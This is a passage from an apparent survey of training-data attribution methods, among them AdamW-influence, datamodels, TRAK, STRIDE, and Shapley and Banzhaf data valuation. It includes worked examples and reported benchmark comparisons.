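| Random combinations | 100 | 0.36 | 0.45 |
| MAGE | 100 | 0.34 | 0.43 |
| SPELL | 100 | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| MAGIC | 500 | 0.91 | 0.995 |

SPELL achieves about half of MAGIC's LDS with a fifth of the replays, a useful reduction in computation that gives up much of MAGIC's accuracy. MAGE did worse than random combinations on the LDS, but its relative error in the scores was lower than SPELL's (0.16 against 0.78, with 100 replays on CIFAR-10). The two measures can differ because a few queries with very large scores can dominate the total error, while the average LDS counts every query equally.

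### Correcting for the optimizer

Methods that store a reusable vector for each example don't have to replay training for every query, but SGD-influence and data value embeddings assume that training used SGD. Most modern models are trained with AdamW, a variant of Adam. AdamW keeps running averages of each parameter's gradient and squared gradient, and divides the first by the square root of the second to set the size of the update. Leaving out an example therefore also changes these averages, which affect later steps.

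Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, introduced AdamW-influence, which follows the disturbance through the parameters and both averages. It takes about three times as much memory and computation as their SGD baseline, an efficient version of SGD-influence based on data value embeddings. They removed single examples from one step of the recorded run and compared the actual effects with both methods' predictions. The table gives Spearman correlations at three learning rates, from highest to lowest:

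| Model and data | Learning rates | AdamW-influence | SGD-influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected network, MNIST | 10⁻³, 10⁻⁴, 10⁻⁵ | 0.21, 0.29, 0.79 | 0.08, 0.24, 0.72 |
| Convolutional network, MNIST | 10⁻³, 10⁻⁴, 10⁻⁵ | 0.09, 0.51, 0.79 | 0.02, 0.12, 0.53 |
| GPT-2, Wikipedia text | 10⁻⁴, 5 × 10⁻⁵, 10⁻⁵ | 0.73, 0.83, 0.84 | 0.37, 0.43, 0.48 |
| Llama 3.2 (1 billion parameters), instructions | 6 × 10⁻⁶, 2 × 10⁻⁶, 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.28, 0.34, 0.67 | 0.16, 0.20, 0.33 |

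Correcting for the optimizer helped in every case, but the learning rate often mattered more. The high correlations for the MNIST networks at the lowest rate are less impressive than they look, because an example's effect is easier to predict when the model has barely changed. Training lasted fewer than 100 steps, and AdamW typically changes a parameter by at most about the learning rate per step, so no parameter could move much more than 0.001.

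Deng and colleagues divide the errors into three kinds: mismatches between the formula and the actual training procedure, approximations in the method, and hardware effects such as rounding. For the fully connected network, hardware effects and some other terms contributed little. Once they had corrected for the optimizer, nearly all the remaining error came from estimating the change in the parameters. This error grew with the learning rate and with the number of steps left in training. They attribute it to the straight-line approximation at each step, but part of it may arise because AdamW-influence also replaces each batch's Hessian with products of gradients.

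They also derived a way to estimate each example's error without retraining. The estimates had a Spearman correlation of 0.83 to 0.89 with the actual errors, so they can help identify less reliable scores.

Because errors build up over time, looking only a few steps ahead can work better than following the whole run. To select data during training, Deng and colleagues drew a set of candidate examples at each step, predicted how each would affect the validation loss K steps later, and trained on the best ones. Setting K to 0 gives plain gradient similarity. In four experiments, on two MNIST networks and two fine-tuning datasets for Llama 3.2, AdamW-influence selected better data than SGD-influence. With K between 2 and 10, it also matched or beat scoring all the data over a complete run and then retraining on the best examples. On MNIST, the best K rose as the learning rate fell, from 5 at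 0.01 to 10 at 0.001 and 25 at 0.0001.

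## What can be learned by retraining on many subsets of the data?

One can measure the effect of changing the training set, rather than predict it, by training many models on random subsets of the data and comparing those trained with a given example to those trained without it. Each model can be used in the comparison for every example, so this takes far fewer training runs than leaving out one example at a time.

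Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, used this approach to study memorization. They define the memorization of training example i as a difference between two probabilities:

$$\mathrm{mem}(i)=\Pr[\text{correct on } i\mid \text{trained with } i]-\Pr[\text{correct on } i\mid \text{trained without } i]$$

Memorization in this sense is self-influence measured by retraining, with accuracy in place of loss. Replacing "correct on i" with "correct on test example j" gives the influence of i on j. Measuring memorization directly for 50,000 images, with a standard error of 0.1, would take about 5 million training runs. Feldman and Zhang instead trained 4,000 networks on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, each on a random 70% of the images. Each image was in the training sets of about 2,800 networks and absent from those of the other 1,200, which keeps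 the sampling error of the difference in accuracy between the two groups below 0.02. The estimates describe an example's average effect in training sets of that size, which can differ from its leave-one-out effect in the full set.

### Rare examples

The experiment tested Feldman's earlier theory of why neural networks memorize odd examples. According to the theory, rare kinds of examples together make up a large part of real data, and the training set may contain only one example of each kind. A learner cannot tell a useful rare example from a mislabeled one, so it has to memorize both to do well on rare test cases.

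The results fit the theory. On ImageNet, 32% of the training images had memorization scores of at least 0.3. Removing them lowered test accuracy by 3.4 percentage points, while removing the same number of random images lowered it by 2.6 points. Feldman and Zhang also found 1,641 pairs in which a memorized training image raised accuracy on a test image of the same class by at least 15 points. These pairs involved 1,462 test images, and for 89% of them, only one training image had an effect that large. In most pairs, the two images looked very similar, and effects above 40 points almost always came from near-duplicates or photos taken together.

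On CIFAR-100, Feldman and Zhang removed the training images in such pairs and retrained 100 times. Accuracy on the 888 affected test images fell from 72% to 45%. Overall accuracy fell by 2.5 points, and these test images account for 2.4 of them, so the removed training images helped almost exclusively with the test images they were paired with. Feldman and Zhang conclude that techniques that limit memorization, such as those that protect privacy, will reduce accuracy most for underrepresented groups.

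They also made training 720 times faster by training one network on all the data, fixing its lower layers, and retraining only the last layer on each subset. Only 38 training images then had memorization above 0.25, compared with 18,099 when they retrained whole networks. The fixed layers had already learned from every image, including those left out of a subset. This is a reason to distrust attribution methods that use only the last layer.

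### Datamodels

Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Datamodels*, turned the comparison into a prediction problem. A datamodel is a simple function that predicts a measurement from the list of examples included in training. It ignores what the examples contain. Fitting one takes four steps:

1. Draw many random subsets S₁, …, Sₘ of the training set, each containing the same fraction α of the examples.
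2. Train a model from scratch on each subset.
3. Record the measurement f(Sⱼ) for the query. Ilyas and colleagues used the margin, the logit of the correct class minus the highest logit of any other class.
4. Fit a linear regression that predicts the measurement from which examples each subset included.

The regression chooses an intercept θ₀ and one weight θᵢ per training example to minimize

$$\frac1m\sum_{j=1}^{m}\Big(f(S_j)-\theta_0-\sum_{i\in S_j}\theta_i\Big)^2+\lambda\sum_i|\theta_i|$$

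The last term, the LASSO penalty, sets most weights to exactly zero, on the assumption that a prediction depends on only a small part of the data. Without this penalty, a fit to 300,000 trained models predicted the measurement on new subsets less accurately than a penalized fit to 10,000. A positive weight means that including the example raises the measurement, which is the reverse of the sign convention used earlier for influence functions.

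For CIFAR-10, Ilyas and colleagues trained 300,000 networks, each on half of the data, and between 600,000 and 1.5 million at each of three other subset sizes. Training a network on half the data took 17 seconds on one GPU, so a machine with eight GPUs could train 40,000 a day. They used the same networks for all 10,000 test images and all 50,000 training images. They trained another 825,000 networks for a second dataset, which consisted of satellite photographs.

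On new random halves of CIFAR-10, predicted margins had a Pearson correlation above 0.99 with actual margins averaged over 100 networks. Part of that correlation reflects differences between the pooled test images, because some have high margins whatever the subset. A harder test removed chosen groups of 10 to 1,280 training images, which leaves a much larger training set than the ones used for fitting. The Spearman correlation between predicted and actual effects was 0.98 for CIFAR-10 and 0.94 for the satellite photographs.

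Datamodels also show how few training examples some predictions depend on. For each of 300 test images, Ilyas and colleagues removed the training images with the largest weights and retrained. For about half of the test images, removing 250 or fewer training images (0.5% of the training set) was enough to make the average model wrong. For a fifth of the test images, removing 40 was enough, while the best alternative method needed to remove more than 600. Mislabeling the chosen images has a stronger effect than removing them, and 35 wrong labels per test image were enough for half of the test set.

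Training images with large weights tend to look like the query, so datamodels can find test images that leaked into the training set. Ilyas and colleagues showed annotators each CIFAR-10 test image next to the ten training images with the largest weights. For about 10% of test images, most annotators judged that one of the ten came from the same scene. Accuracy on such images is a poor measure of how well a classifier handles new ones. The full list of weights for a query can also describe it, and clustering test images by these lists produced groups with shared visual features.

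Fitting a datamodel by ordinary least squares gives Feldman and Zhang's estimates, apart from a constant factor, when each subset is half the data and the measurement is whether the model is correct. Datamodels nevertheless predicted model outputs better than those estimates in every comparison by Ilyas and colleagues. Their datamodels used far more trained models, the LASSO penalty, and a measurement that records confidence as well as correctness.

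### Two examples and four subsets

The earlier case of two identical examples shows what a linear fit can miss. The classifier is right 50% of the time without either copy and 90% of the time with one or both. If all four subsets are equally common, the best linear fit has an intercept of 60 and a weight of 20 for each copy:

| Subset | Actual accuracy | Linear prediction | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
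| Neither | 50% | 60% | 10 too high |
| A only | 90% | 80% | 10 too low |
| B only | 90% | 80% | 10 too low |
| Both | 90% | 100% | 10 too high |

The fit correctly predicts a 40-point drop when both copies are removed, but wrongly predicts a 20-point drop when only one is. No choice of weights can avoid such errors, because the effect of A depends on whether B is present, which statisticians call an interaction.

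Subset size also changes the weights. If each copy is included with probability p, the best weight is 40 × (1 − p), because a copy helps only when the other is absent. The weight is 36 when subsets contain 10% of the data, 20 at 50% and 10 at 75%. It approaches zero, the leave-one-out effect, as the subsets approach the full training set. Smaller subsets therefore help reveal large groups of similar examples. Larger subsets suit queries that depend on a few unusual examples, whose effects are hard to isolate when most of the data are missing. Ilyas and colleagues found that only the 10% datamodel identified the near-duplicates for some test images, while only the 50% datamodel did for others.

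### When a linear fit is enough

Saunshi, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Influence Functions and Datamodels via Harmonic Analysis*, explain these patterns mathematically. Let xᵢ be 1 if training includes example i and −1 if it does not. Any function of the included examples is a sum of terms for single examples, pairs, triples and so on. For the two copies, with p = ½, it is

$$f=80+10x_A+10x_B-10x_Ax_B$$

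Saunshi and colleagues proved that the best linear datamodel keeps only the constant and the single-example terms, and that its mean squared error is the sum of the squared coefficients of the terms it drops (after rescaling the variables if p is not ½). Here it drops only −10x_Ax_B, so the error is 100, which matches the table. They also proved that each weight equals the average effect of adding that example to a random subset.

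A linear fit is therefore good when interactions are small. Saunshi and colleagues argue that they often are, because two training sets that share many examples should produce similar models. They measure this with noise stability, the average product of the measurements from two overlapping random subsets, divided by the average squared measurement. Writing this ratio as h̄(ρ), where ρ sets how similar the two subsets are, they show that

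$$\frac{\text{squared interactions}}{\text{average squared measurement}}\le\frac{1-\bar h(\rho)}{1-\rho^2}$$

The number of training runs needed to estimate the left-hand side does not grow with the size of the dataset, so researchers can check whether a linear datamodel would work before fitting one. In an experiment with 1,000 test images, the share that a linear datamodel would miss was below 10% for almost half. But that is a lenient standard, because the denominator includes the constant term. For the two copies, the share is only 1.5% (100 out of 6,700), although the interaction causes a third of the variation between subsets. Including the constant term may also partly explain why the fit looked best for images on which models were confidently right or wrong.

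The theory also describes cases in which adding up individual effects badly underestimates the effect of removing a whole group. Suppose a model answers a query correctly only if its training data included more than half of 100 related examples, and each subset includes each example with probability 75%. Removing one example then matters only if exactly 50 of the other 99 are present, which happens in about one in 11 million subsets. The individual effects add up to about 0.00001, yet removing all 100 examples lowers the probability of a correct answer from nearly 1 to 0.

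Changing the measurement can fix this. If the probability of a correct answer, P, rises along an S-shaped logistic curve as more related examples are included, then the log-odds, log(P/(1 − P)), rise in a straight line, so the effects of individual examples add up exactly. The margin behaves similarly, which helps explain why Ilyas and colleagues' linear fits worked.

### TRAK

Datamodels predict well, but few developers can train their model 300,000 times. Park and colleagues' TRAK approximates a datamodel using between a few and a hundred trained models. It replaces the network with a logistic regression, for which a good formula for the leave-one-out effect already exists.

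The derivation uses the log-odds of the correct answer as the measurement, f = log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability the model gives to that answer. The usual loss, −log p, is then log(1 + e⁻ᶠ), the loss of a logistic regression whose output is f. A neural network's f is not linear in its parameters, so TRAK uses a straight-line approximation around the trained parameters θ̂:

$$f(z,\theta)\approx f(z,\hat\theta)+\nabla f(z,\hat\theta)^\top(\theta-\hat\theta)$$

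The approximation is linear in θ, with the gradient ∇f in place of the input features. Training it amounts to fitting a logistic regression on the examples' gradients.

These gradients have millions of entries, so TRAK compresses each one to between 1,000 and 20,000 numbers by multiplying it by a random matrix P, giving φ(z) = Pᵀ∇f(z, θ̂). Such random projections approximately preserve inner products. P can be too large to store, so Park and colleagues' software generates its entries when needed.

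One Newton step then estimates the effect of removing example i from this logistic regression:

$$f(\hat\theta)-f(\hat\theta_{-i})\approx\frac{\varphi(z)^\top(\Phi^\top R\,\Phi)^{-1}\varphi(z_i)\,(1-p_i)}{1-h_i}$$

Φ stacks the compressed gradients of all the training examples, R is a diagonal matrix with entries pᵢ(1 − pᵢ), and hᵢ is the leverage. Park and colleagues found that leaving out hᵢ made no difference to the LDS and that leaving out R raised it, so they dropped both. Averaging over M models gives the final score:

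$$\tau_i=\Big[\frac1M\sum_{m=1}^{M}\varphi_m(z)^\top(\Phi_m^\top\Phi_m)^{-1}\varphi_m(z_i)\Big]\cdot\Big[\frac1M\sum_{m=1}^{M}(1-p_{i,m})\Big]$$

The product φ(z)ᵀφ(zᵢ) alone would measure how similar the two gradients are. The inverse matrix (ΦᵀΦ)⁻¹ gives less weight to directions that many training gradients share, much as the inverse Hessian does in an influence function. The factor 1 − pᵢ is the size of the loss's slope with respect to f, so examples that the model already fits well get low scores. Tests on the cat and dog images from CIFAR-10 show how much each part contributes:

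| Version of TRAK | LDS |
|---|---|
| Full formula | 0.50 |
| Averaging whole scores instead of the two brackets separately | 0.42 |
| Without the factor 1 − pᵢ | 0.39 |
| Without the inverse matrix | 0.06 |

Averaging over models reduces the effect of the random seed. Park and colleagues train each model on a different random half of the data, which also helps with redundancy because some models are trained on only one of two similar examples. With a single model, the LDS on the cat and dog images was 0.10. Checkpoints from the same run can also be averaged. On CIFAR-10, 100 checkpoints from five runs gave an LDS of 0.33, compared with 0.36 for 100 independent models.

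An optional last step moves every score toward zero by a fixed amount, so the scores closest to zero become zero. Like the LASSO penalty, it assumes that only a few examples matter. It helped on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet but not on tasks with two classes.

### Accuracy and cost

Park and colleagues compared TRAK with datamodels and influence functions on image classifiers and on a language model fine-tuned to judge whether a sentence answers a question. Each cell gives the LDS, the number of trained models and the GPU time:

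| Task | TRAK | Datamodels | Influence functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.27 (20 models, 20 minutes) | 0.20 (5,000 models, 42 hours) | 0.04 (1 model, 330 hours) |
| Question answering | 0.42 (10 models, 11 hours) | 0.34 (20,000 models, 2,900 hours) | 0.11 (1 model, 300 hours) |
| ImageNet | 0.19 (100 models, 49 hours) | 0.14 (30,000 models, 8,750 hours) | 0.04 (20 models, over 1,600 hours) |

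TRAK was more accurate than datamodels that used over 100 times as much computation, although datamodels can overtake it when they have even more trained models. The comparison with influence functions is less informative because that baseline used only the last layer. When Park and colleagues restricted TRAK to the last layer, its LDS on the question task fell from 0.59 (with 100 models) to 0.20, about the same as for influence functions. Much of TRAK's advantage over influence functions seems to come from using the whole network's gradients.

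TRAK also did well when Park and colleagues removed its top-ranked examples and retrained. For a model that matches images with captions, they measured how much the similarity between an image and its caption fell. Removing the 400 training pairs that TRAK ranked highest, less than 0.5% of the data, lowered it by 0.36, while removing the most similar pairs lowered it by 0.11. Removing the pairs that TracIn ranked highest had no significant effect. In a search for fragile CIFAR-10 predictions, TRAK with 100 models was about as effective as datamodels fitted to 50,000 models. With a hundredth of the computation, TRAK also reproduced an earlier datamodel finding that training on randomly cropped and flipped images makes a classifier rely on webs to recognize spiders.

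On CIFAR-10, individual TRAK scores had a Spearman correlation of only 0.26 with datamodel weights, compared with 0.03 for influence functions. TRAK can therefore predict the combined effect of many examples fairly well without ranking individual examples as a datamodel would.

Later comparisons had mixed results. TRAK did poorly in Ilyas and Engstrom's single-seed test on a language model and in Wu and colleagues' search for planted errors. In *STRIDE*, however, Dagli, Harrasse and colleagues (2026) tested DsDm, a related method for choosing pretraining data, on four fine-tuning datasets. DsDm had the highest LDS of the gradient-based methods on all four, between 0.12 and 0.26. Other researchers have adapted TRAK to image generators.

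### What random projection preserves

*Under the Influence* gives the usual justification for compressing gradients, the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, which guarantees that a random projection approximately preserves inner products. However, *A Unified Theory of Random Projection for Influence Functions* (2026) points out that this is not enough. With F for the curvature matrix and P now written as the matrix that multiplies a gradient directly, the compressed score is

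$$(Pg)^\top\big(PFP^\top+\lambda I\big)^{-1}(Pg')$$

The inverse can greatly magnify small errors in directions where the loss curves gently.

The earlier example with curvatures of 100 and 1 shows the problem. The query's gradient was (1, 1), and training examples A and B had gradients (10, 0) and (0, 1). The correct influence scores were 0.1 for A and 1 for B. Projecting everything onto the single direction (1, 1)/√2 preserves the query's inner products with A and B exactly, at 10 and 1, but replaces the two curvatures with their average, 50.5. The scores become 0.20 for A and 0.02 for B, which reverses the ranking.

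Without damping, a projection preserves the scores exactly if it maps no two different combinations of training gradients to the same point. This requires at least as many dimensions as there are linearly independent training gradients. TRAK used 20,000 dimensions for CIFAR-10, but the gradients of its 50,000 training images may span more than that. Damping relaxes the requirement by limiting how much the inverse can magnify directions of low curvature. The theory covers undamped projection (used by TRAK), damped projection, and layer-by-layer projection (used by LoGra).

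Preserving the scores exactly may not be the best goal. On the cat and dog images, keeping more numbers after compression first raised TRAK's LDS, then lowered it. Park and colleagues suspect that compression also suppresses noise, since the best number to keep grew as they averaged over more models.

### Recovering many scores from few subsets

Dagli and colleagues' method, STRIDE, returns to subsets but avoids retraining. It relies on compressed sensing, a technique for recovering a long list of numbers from a few combined measurements when most of the numbers are close to zero. Let M be a table with a row for each of K subsets and a column for each of n training examples, with a 1 wherever the subset contains the example. If w lists the examples' influence scores and y lists the effects of the subsets on the query, then

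$$y\approx Mw$$

With fewer subsets than examples, infinitely many lists w fit the measurements. STRIDE chooses among them with the same LASSO penalty as a datamodel. In theory, if only s of the n examples matter and the subsets overlap in a suitable way, the number of subsets needed grows as s log(n/s). For 50 influential examples out of 11.4 million, s log(n/s) is about 617, which must be multiplied by an unknown constant to give the number of subsets needed. Dagli and colleagues used 1,000 subsets.

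To get the subset effects, STRIDE leaves the model's parameters fixed and learns a small correction to its output for each subset. Writing h(x) for the model's internal representation of a text and o(x) for its logits, the corrected logits are

$$\tilde o_k(x)=o(x)+B(h(x))\,a_k$$

The subsets share the network B, and each has its own small matrix aₖ. Training rewards corrections that improve predictions on their own subset's texts, leave predictions on other texts unchanged, and have additive effects. Applying all the corrections to a new query gives y.

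Dagli and colleagues describe the corrections as grounded in retraining, but their procedure uses no retrained models. Each correction imitates a model that has learned more from one subset, which may differ from what a model would lose without it. The evidence that the two correspond comes from the LDS, which they measured on language models with 286 million to 1.38 billion parameters:

| Method | LDS, smallest model | LDS, largest model | Hours for largest model |
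|---|---|---|---|
| General-purpose text similarity (GTE) | 0.10 | 0.13 | 3 |
| LoGra | 0.11 | 0.11 | 52 (extrapolated) |
| AirRep, a learned text-similarity score | 0.14 | not feasible | 116 (extrapolated) |
| STRIDE | 0.16 | 0.17 | 10 |

STRIDE had the highest LDS at every size and took much less time than LoGra or AirRep. On fine-tuning data, it did better than AirRep on two datasets and worse on the other two. Dagli and colleagues did not compare it with TRAK.

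These correlations are low in absolute terms. A rank correlation of 0.17 accounts for about 3% of the variation in ranks, and a text-similarity model that uses no information about the model under study reached 0.13. Like datamodels, STRIDE also assumes that the effects of examples add up and that few examples matter. The redundancy of pretraining text makes both assumptions less plausible.

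## How should credit be divided when examples overlap?

When training examples overlap, the effect of each one depends on which others are present. The Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 as a way to divide the proceeds of a joint venture, accounts for this by averaging. If we add the training examples one at a time and retrain the model after each addition, an example's marginal contribution is the change in the measurement when we add it. Its Shapley value is the average of this change over all possible orders.

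In the earlier case of two identical examples, whichever copy arrives first adds 40 points of accuracy, and the other adds nothing. Each copy comes first in half of the orders, so its Shapley value is 20 points. Its leave-one-out effect is zero because that measure counts only what the copy adds when it arrives last.

Orders in which the same examples arrive before example i give the same marginal contribution, so one can write the average as a sum over subsets S of the other n − 1 examples:

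$$\phi_i=\frac1n\sum_{S\subseteq D\setminus\{i\}}\frac{f(S\cup\{i\})-f(S)}{\binom{n-1}{|S|}}$$

Here D is the full training set and f(S) is the measurement after training on S. The binomial coefficient is the number of subsets of the same size as S, so every size from 0 to n − 1 has the same total weight. Shapley proved that only this formula satisfies four conditions, known as axioms:

| Axiom | What it requires for training data |
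|---|---|
| Null player | An example that never changes the measurement, whatever else is in the training set, has a value of zero |
| Symmetry | Two examples that always have the same effect have the same value |
| Linearity | If the measurement is a sum over queries, an example's value is the sum of its values for each query |
| Efficiency | The values of all examples add up to the total gain from training on all of them |

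Ghorbani and Zou brought the Shapley value to machine learning as Data Shapley. Their preprint leaves out efficiency and states that the other three axioms determine the formula up to a constant. This is a mistake, because leave-one-out effects also satisfy those three. They violate only efficiency, since the two copies' effects add up to 0 instead of 40.

### Estimating the values

Exact Shapley values require a training run for every subset, and 1,000 examples have about 10³⁰¹ subsets. Data Shapley estimates them by sampling random orders of the examples. For each order, it adds the examples one at a time, retrains after each addition, and credits each example with the change in performance. Examples added late usually change performance little, so once performance is close enough to the full model's, the method stops and counts the remaining contributions as zero. It then averages each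 example's credit over many orders.

Credit can also be divided among whole sources of data. Ghorbani and Zou valued the patient records from each of 22 British health centers for predicting cancer. The Nottingham center's records had a clearly negative value for predicting colon cancer. Age was the strongest predictor in the data as a whole, but in Nottingham the diagnosed and healthy patients did not differ significantly in age, which may explain the result.

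There is a fast exact calculation for nearest-neighbor classifiers, in which the K closest training points vote on the label. Number the points by distance, with 1 the closest, and let cᵢ be 1 if point i has the query's correct label and 0 otherwise. If the measurement is the number of correct votes divided by K, then

$$\phi_n=\frac{c_n}{n},\qquad \phi_i=\phi_{i+1}+\frac{c_i-c_{i+1}}{K}\cdot\frac{\min(K,i)}{i}$$

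Points i and i + 1 are interchangeable unless their labels differ and fewer than K closer points are present. The last factor is the probability that fewer than K closer points are present. The calculation starts at the farthest point and works inward, so sorting the points takes most of the time. *Efficient Task-Specific Data Valuation for Nearest Neighbor Algorithms* (2019) introduced the method and tested it on up to 10 million points. Researchers often use these values in place of those for a larger model, but the values measure how the data contribute to a nearest-neighbor algorithm, not to the larger model.

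### Other ways to weight subsets

The Shapley value weights all subset sizes equally, and that choice is open to debate. An example's weight in the best linear datamodel depends on p, the probability of including each example. For each of the two copies, this weight was 40 × (1 − p). An example's Shapley value is the average of its weight over all values of p from 0 to 1.

Kwon and Zou (2021), in *Beta Shapley*, drop the efficiency axiom, which allows other weightings. Their method averages over p using a beta distribution, whose two parameters determine whether small or large subsets count most. The choice matters a great deal for the two copies:

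| Method | Subsets that count most | Value of each copy |
|---|---|---|
| Beta(16, 1) | Very small | 37.6 |
| Beta(4, 1) | Small | 32 |
| Data Shapley | All sizes equally | 20 |
| Data Banzhaf | About half the data | 20 |
| Beta(1, 4) | Large | 8 |
| Leave-one-out | All the other data | 0 |

Kwon and Zou favor small subsets because an example's effect on a large one is tiny and easily lost in noise. In datasets of 200 examples with a tenth of the labels flipped, mislabeled and clean examples had clearly different average effects on small subsets. On subsets of more than about 150 examples, the difference was no longer detectable.

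Random seeds add more noise. In *Data Banzhaf*, Wang and Jia (2022) estimated values for 20 CIFAR-10 images in five runs that differed only in random seed. The average rank correlation between runs was 0.856 for Banzhaf values, but only 0.038 for Shapley values and 0.001 for leave-one-out effects, so the Shapley and leave-one-out rankings were practically useless.

The Banzhaf value, which comes from the study of voting power, gives every subset the same weight:

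$$\phi_i^{\text{Banzhaf}}=\frac{1}{2^{n-1}}\sum_{S\subseteq D\setminus\{i\}}\big[f(S\cup\{i\})-f(S)\big]$$

Most subsets contain about half the data, so this amounts to setting p to ½. The Shapley value gives the one empty subset as much weight as all the subsets of half the data combined, so an error in a single measurement can change it a lot. Wang and Jia proved that equal weights tolerate the most noise. Suppose that, at every subset size, the average effects of two examples differ by at least τ. With 20 examples, their result implies that errors cannot reverse the order of the two if the typical error per subset is below 0.5τ for Banzhaf values, 0.013τ for Shapley values and 0.001τ for leave-one-out effects. These limits assume the worst possible distribution of errors across subsets.

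Banzhaf values are also easier to estimate, because every trained model can be used to estimate every example's value, as in Feldman and Zhang's method. When Wang and Jia trained networks on examples sampled according to their values, Banzhaf values gave the best or joint-best accuracy on 11 of 13 datasets, though often by a small margin.

### Dividing credit within one training run

All these methods need many training runs, which rules them out for large language models. In-Run Data Shapley, which Wang, Mittal and colleagues (2024), in *Data Shapley in One Training Run*, introduced, needs only one. At each training step, it considers how much the query's loss would have fallen if the step had used only some of the examples in the batch. It divides this fall by Shapley value and adds up each example's credit over the run. For a step with learning rate η and batch B, example i receives approximately

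$$\eta\,\nabla f^\top g_i-\frac{\eta^2}{2}\,g_i^\top H_f\sum_{j\in B}g_j$$

Here gᵢ is the gradient of the example's loss, and H_f is the Hessian of the query's loss. The first term is the one-step approximation that TracIn uses, and the second accounts for overlap within the batch.

Suppose the query's loss is ½(3 − θ)², θ is 0, and a batch contains two identical examples that would each move θ by 1. One alone would lower the loss by 2.5, and both together would lower it by 4. The first-order term credits each copy with 3, for a total of 6. The second-order term subtracts 1 from each, leaving each copy with 2 and giving the correct total of 4.

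The correction does not cover copies in different batches. The earlier copy usually gets more credit because the model has more left to learn at that point. Like TracIn, the method divides credit for what happened in the actual training run and does not estimate the effect of removing an example.

The method saves computation by calculating the inner product of two examples' gradients without forming either gradient. For a layer with input a and output gradient b, as in K-FAC, the inner product is (a₁ᵀa₂)(b₁ᵀb₂), and ordinary training already computes these vectors. For a small GPT-2 model, computing the first term barely slowed training, and computing both terms roughly doubled the training time.

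Wang, Mittal and colleagues trained this model on part of the Pile, a public text collection that its makers had already filtered for quality. About 16% of the passages had negative values. A new model trained without these passages reached the same test loss in about 25% fewer steps. This saved less computation than the run that produced the values had used, so the filtering reduces total computation only if developers can reuse the filtered data.

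Another test used a short story about a violinist as the query. A Wikipedia passage about a musician ranked around 142nd of some 320,000 training passages, but around 20,917th by BM25. Wang, Mittal and colleagues see this as a reason to pay creators even when an output copies none of their words. But a passage can rank high among so many and still contribute very little.

The queries must be available before training starts, and the formula assumes SGD. Wang, Mittal and colleagues used it as an approximation for models trained with Adam, while *In-Run Data Shapley for Adam Optimizer* (2026) addresses Adam directly.

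### Ignoring irrelevant examples

Another way to save computation is to consider only the training examples that could affect the prediction for a given query. *Local Shapley* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) calls these the query's support set. For a nearest-neighbor classifier, the support set contains the points closest to the query, and for a decision tree, the points that follow nearly the same path as the query. The method samples subsets of each support set, trains on each distinct subset once, and reuses the result for every query whose support set contains that subset.

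This reduced the number of training runs from 1.1 billion to 0.9 million for a nearest-neighbor classifier of handwritten digits, and from 28.2 million to 1.7 million for a neural network on graph data. Across four kinds of model, the local values had a Pearson correlation of 0.52 to 0.84 with ordinary Shapley values. The approximation is good if examples outside the support set barely change the effects of those inside it. This condition is harder to justify for deep networks, because every example can change shared parameters.

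Local values that matched ordinary Shapley values more closely were not more useful for choosing data. With support sets of 3 digits, the local values had a correlation of 0.62 with ordinary Shapley values, and training on the top-valued 10% of the data gave 71.7% accuracy. With 20 digits, the correlation was 0.90 and accuracy was 70.5%. Choosing the top 10% by ordinary Shapley values gave 60.0% accuracy.

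### Do the axioms make the division fair?

The axioms concern only how examples affect the measurement. Symmetry gives equal credit to an original and a copy, regardless of who did the work. *Towards Data Valuation via Asymmetric Data Shapley* (2024) considers a company that copies a dataset other people created and adds it to the training data. The creators' values fall considerably, and the company receives the difference. The proposed remedy drops symmetry and favors the original creators, which requires establishing whose data came first.

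Efficiency is a natural requirement for dividing a fixed sum of money. It matters less for ranking examples, since multiplying every value by the same number leaves the order unchanged. Kwon and Zou therefore consider it inessential in machine learning. Without it, though, more than one formula satisfies the remaining axioms, and the two copies can each receive anything from 0 to 40 points.

An example's effect on a training set of ten is mostly irrelevant to predicting what a model trained on millions would lose without it. But redundant examples receive credit only if small subsets are counted. Predicting the effect of a removal therefore requires a different weighting of subsets than sharing credit for what the model learned.

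Paying data sellers according to Shapley values gives them an incentive to copy their data. In an example from *A Marketplace for Data* (2018), two sellers with identical data each receive half the payment. If one submits a second copy, that seller's share rises to two thirds, although the model has not improved. *Replication-Robust Payoff-Allocation for Machine Learning Data Markets* (2020) proves that Shapley values reward copying whenever copies add nothing and contributions shrink as the dataset grows. Under the same conditions, copying does not increase a seller's total Banzhaf value or leave-one-out effect.

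This protection is weaker than it sounds. Suppose sellers A and B each own one of the two identical examples, and A submits more copies:

| Copies from A | Shapley values of A and B | Banzhaf values of A and B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 and 20 | 20 and 20 |
| 2 | 26.7 and 13.3 | 20 and 10 |
| 3 | 30 and 10 | 15 and 5 |

A's Banzhaf value never rises, but B's falls faster, so if a buyer divides a fixed sum in proportion to the values, A's share grows exactly as it does with Shapley values. Leave-one-out effects avoid this problem only because they are zero for both sellers.

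### Choosing data by Shapley value

People often use Shapley values to select training data by keeping the examples with the highest values. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2024) proved in *Rethinking Data Shapley for Data Selection Tasks* that this can work no better than chance. Without assumptions about the measurement, no rule that uses only the Shapley values can guarantee better results than guessing which of two subsets would train the better model. The n values summarize 2ⁿ − 1 possible measurements, so very different sets of measurements can produce the same values. The theorem also covers Banzhaf values and leave-one-out effects.

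Their example has three hospitals or companies, called clients, that contribute data for a test with three equally common kinds of question. Either each client has data on a different kind, or clients 1 and 2 both have the same data on two kinds and client 3 has data on the remaining kind:

| Clients included | Accuracy if all data differ | Accuracy if 1 and 2 have the same data |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
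| 3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 1 and 2 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| 1 and 3 | 2/3 | 1 |
| All three | 1 | 1 |

Every client has a Shapley value of 1/3 in both cases. A buyer who can afford two datasets therefore cannot tell from these values that one of them should be client 3's when clients 1 and 2 overlap.

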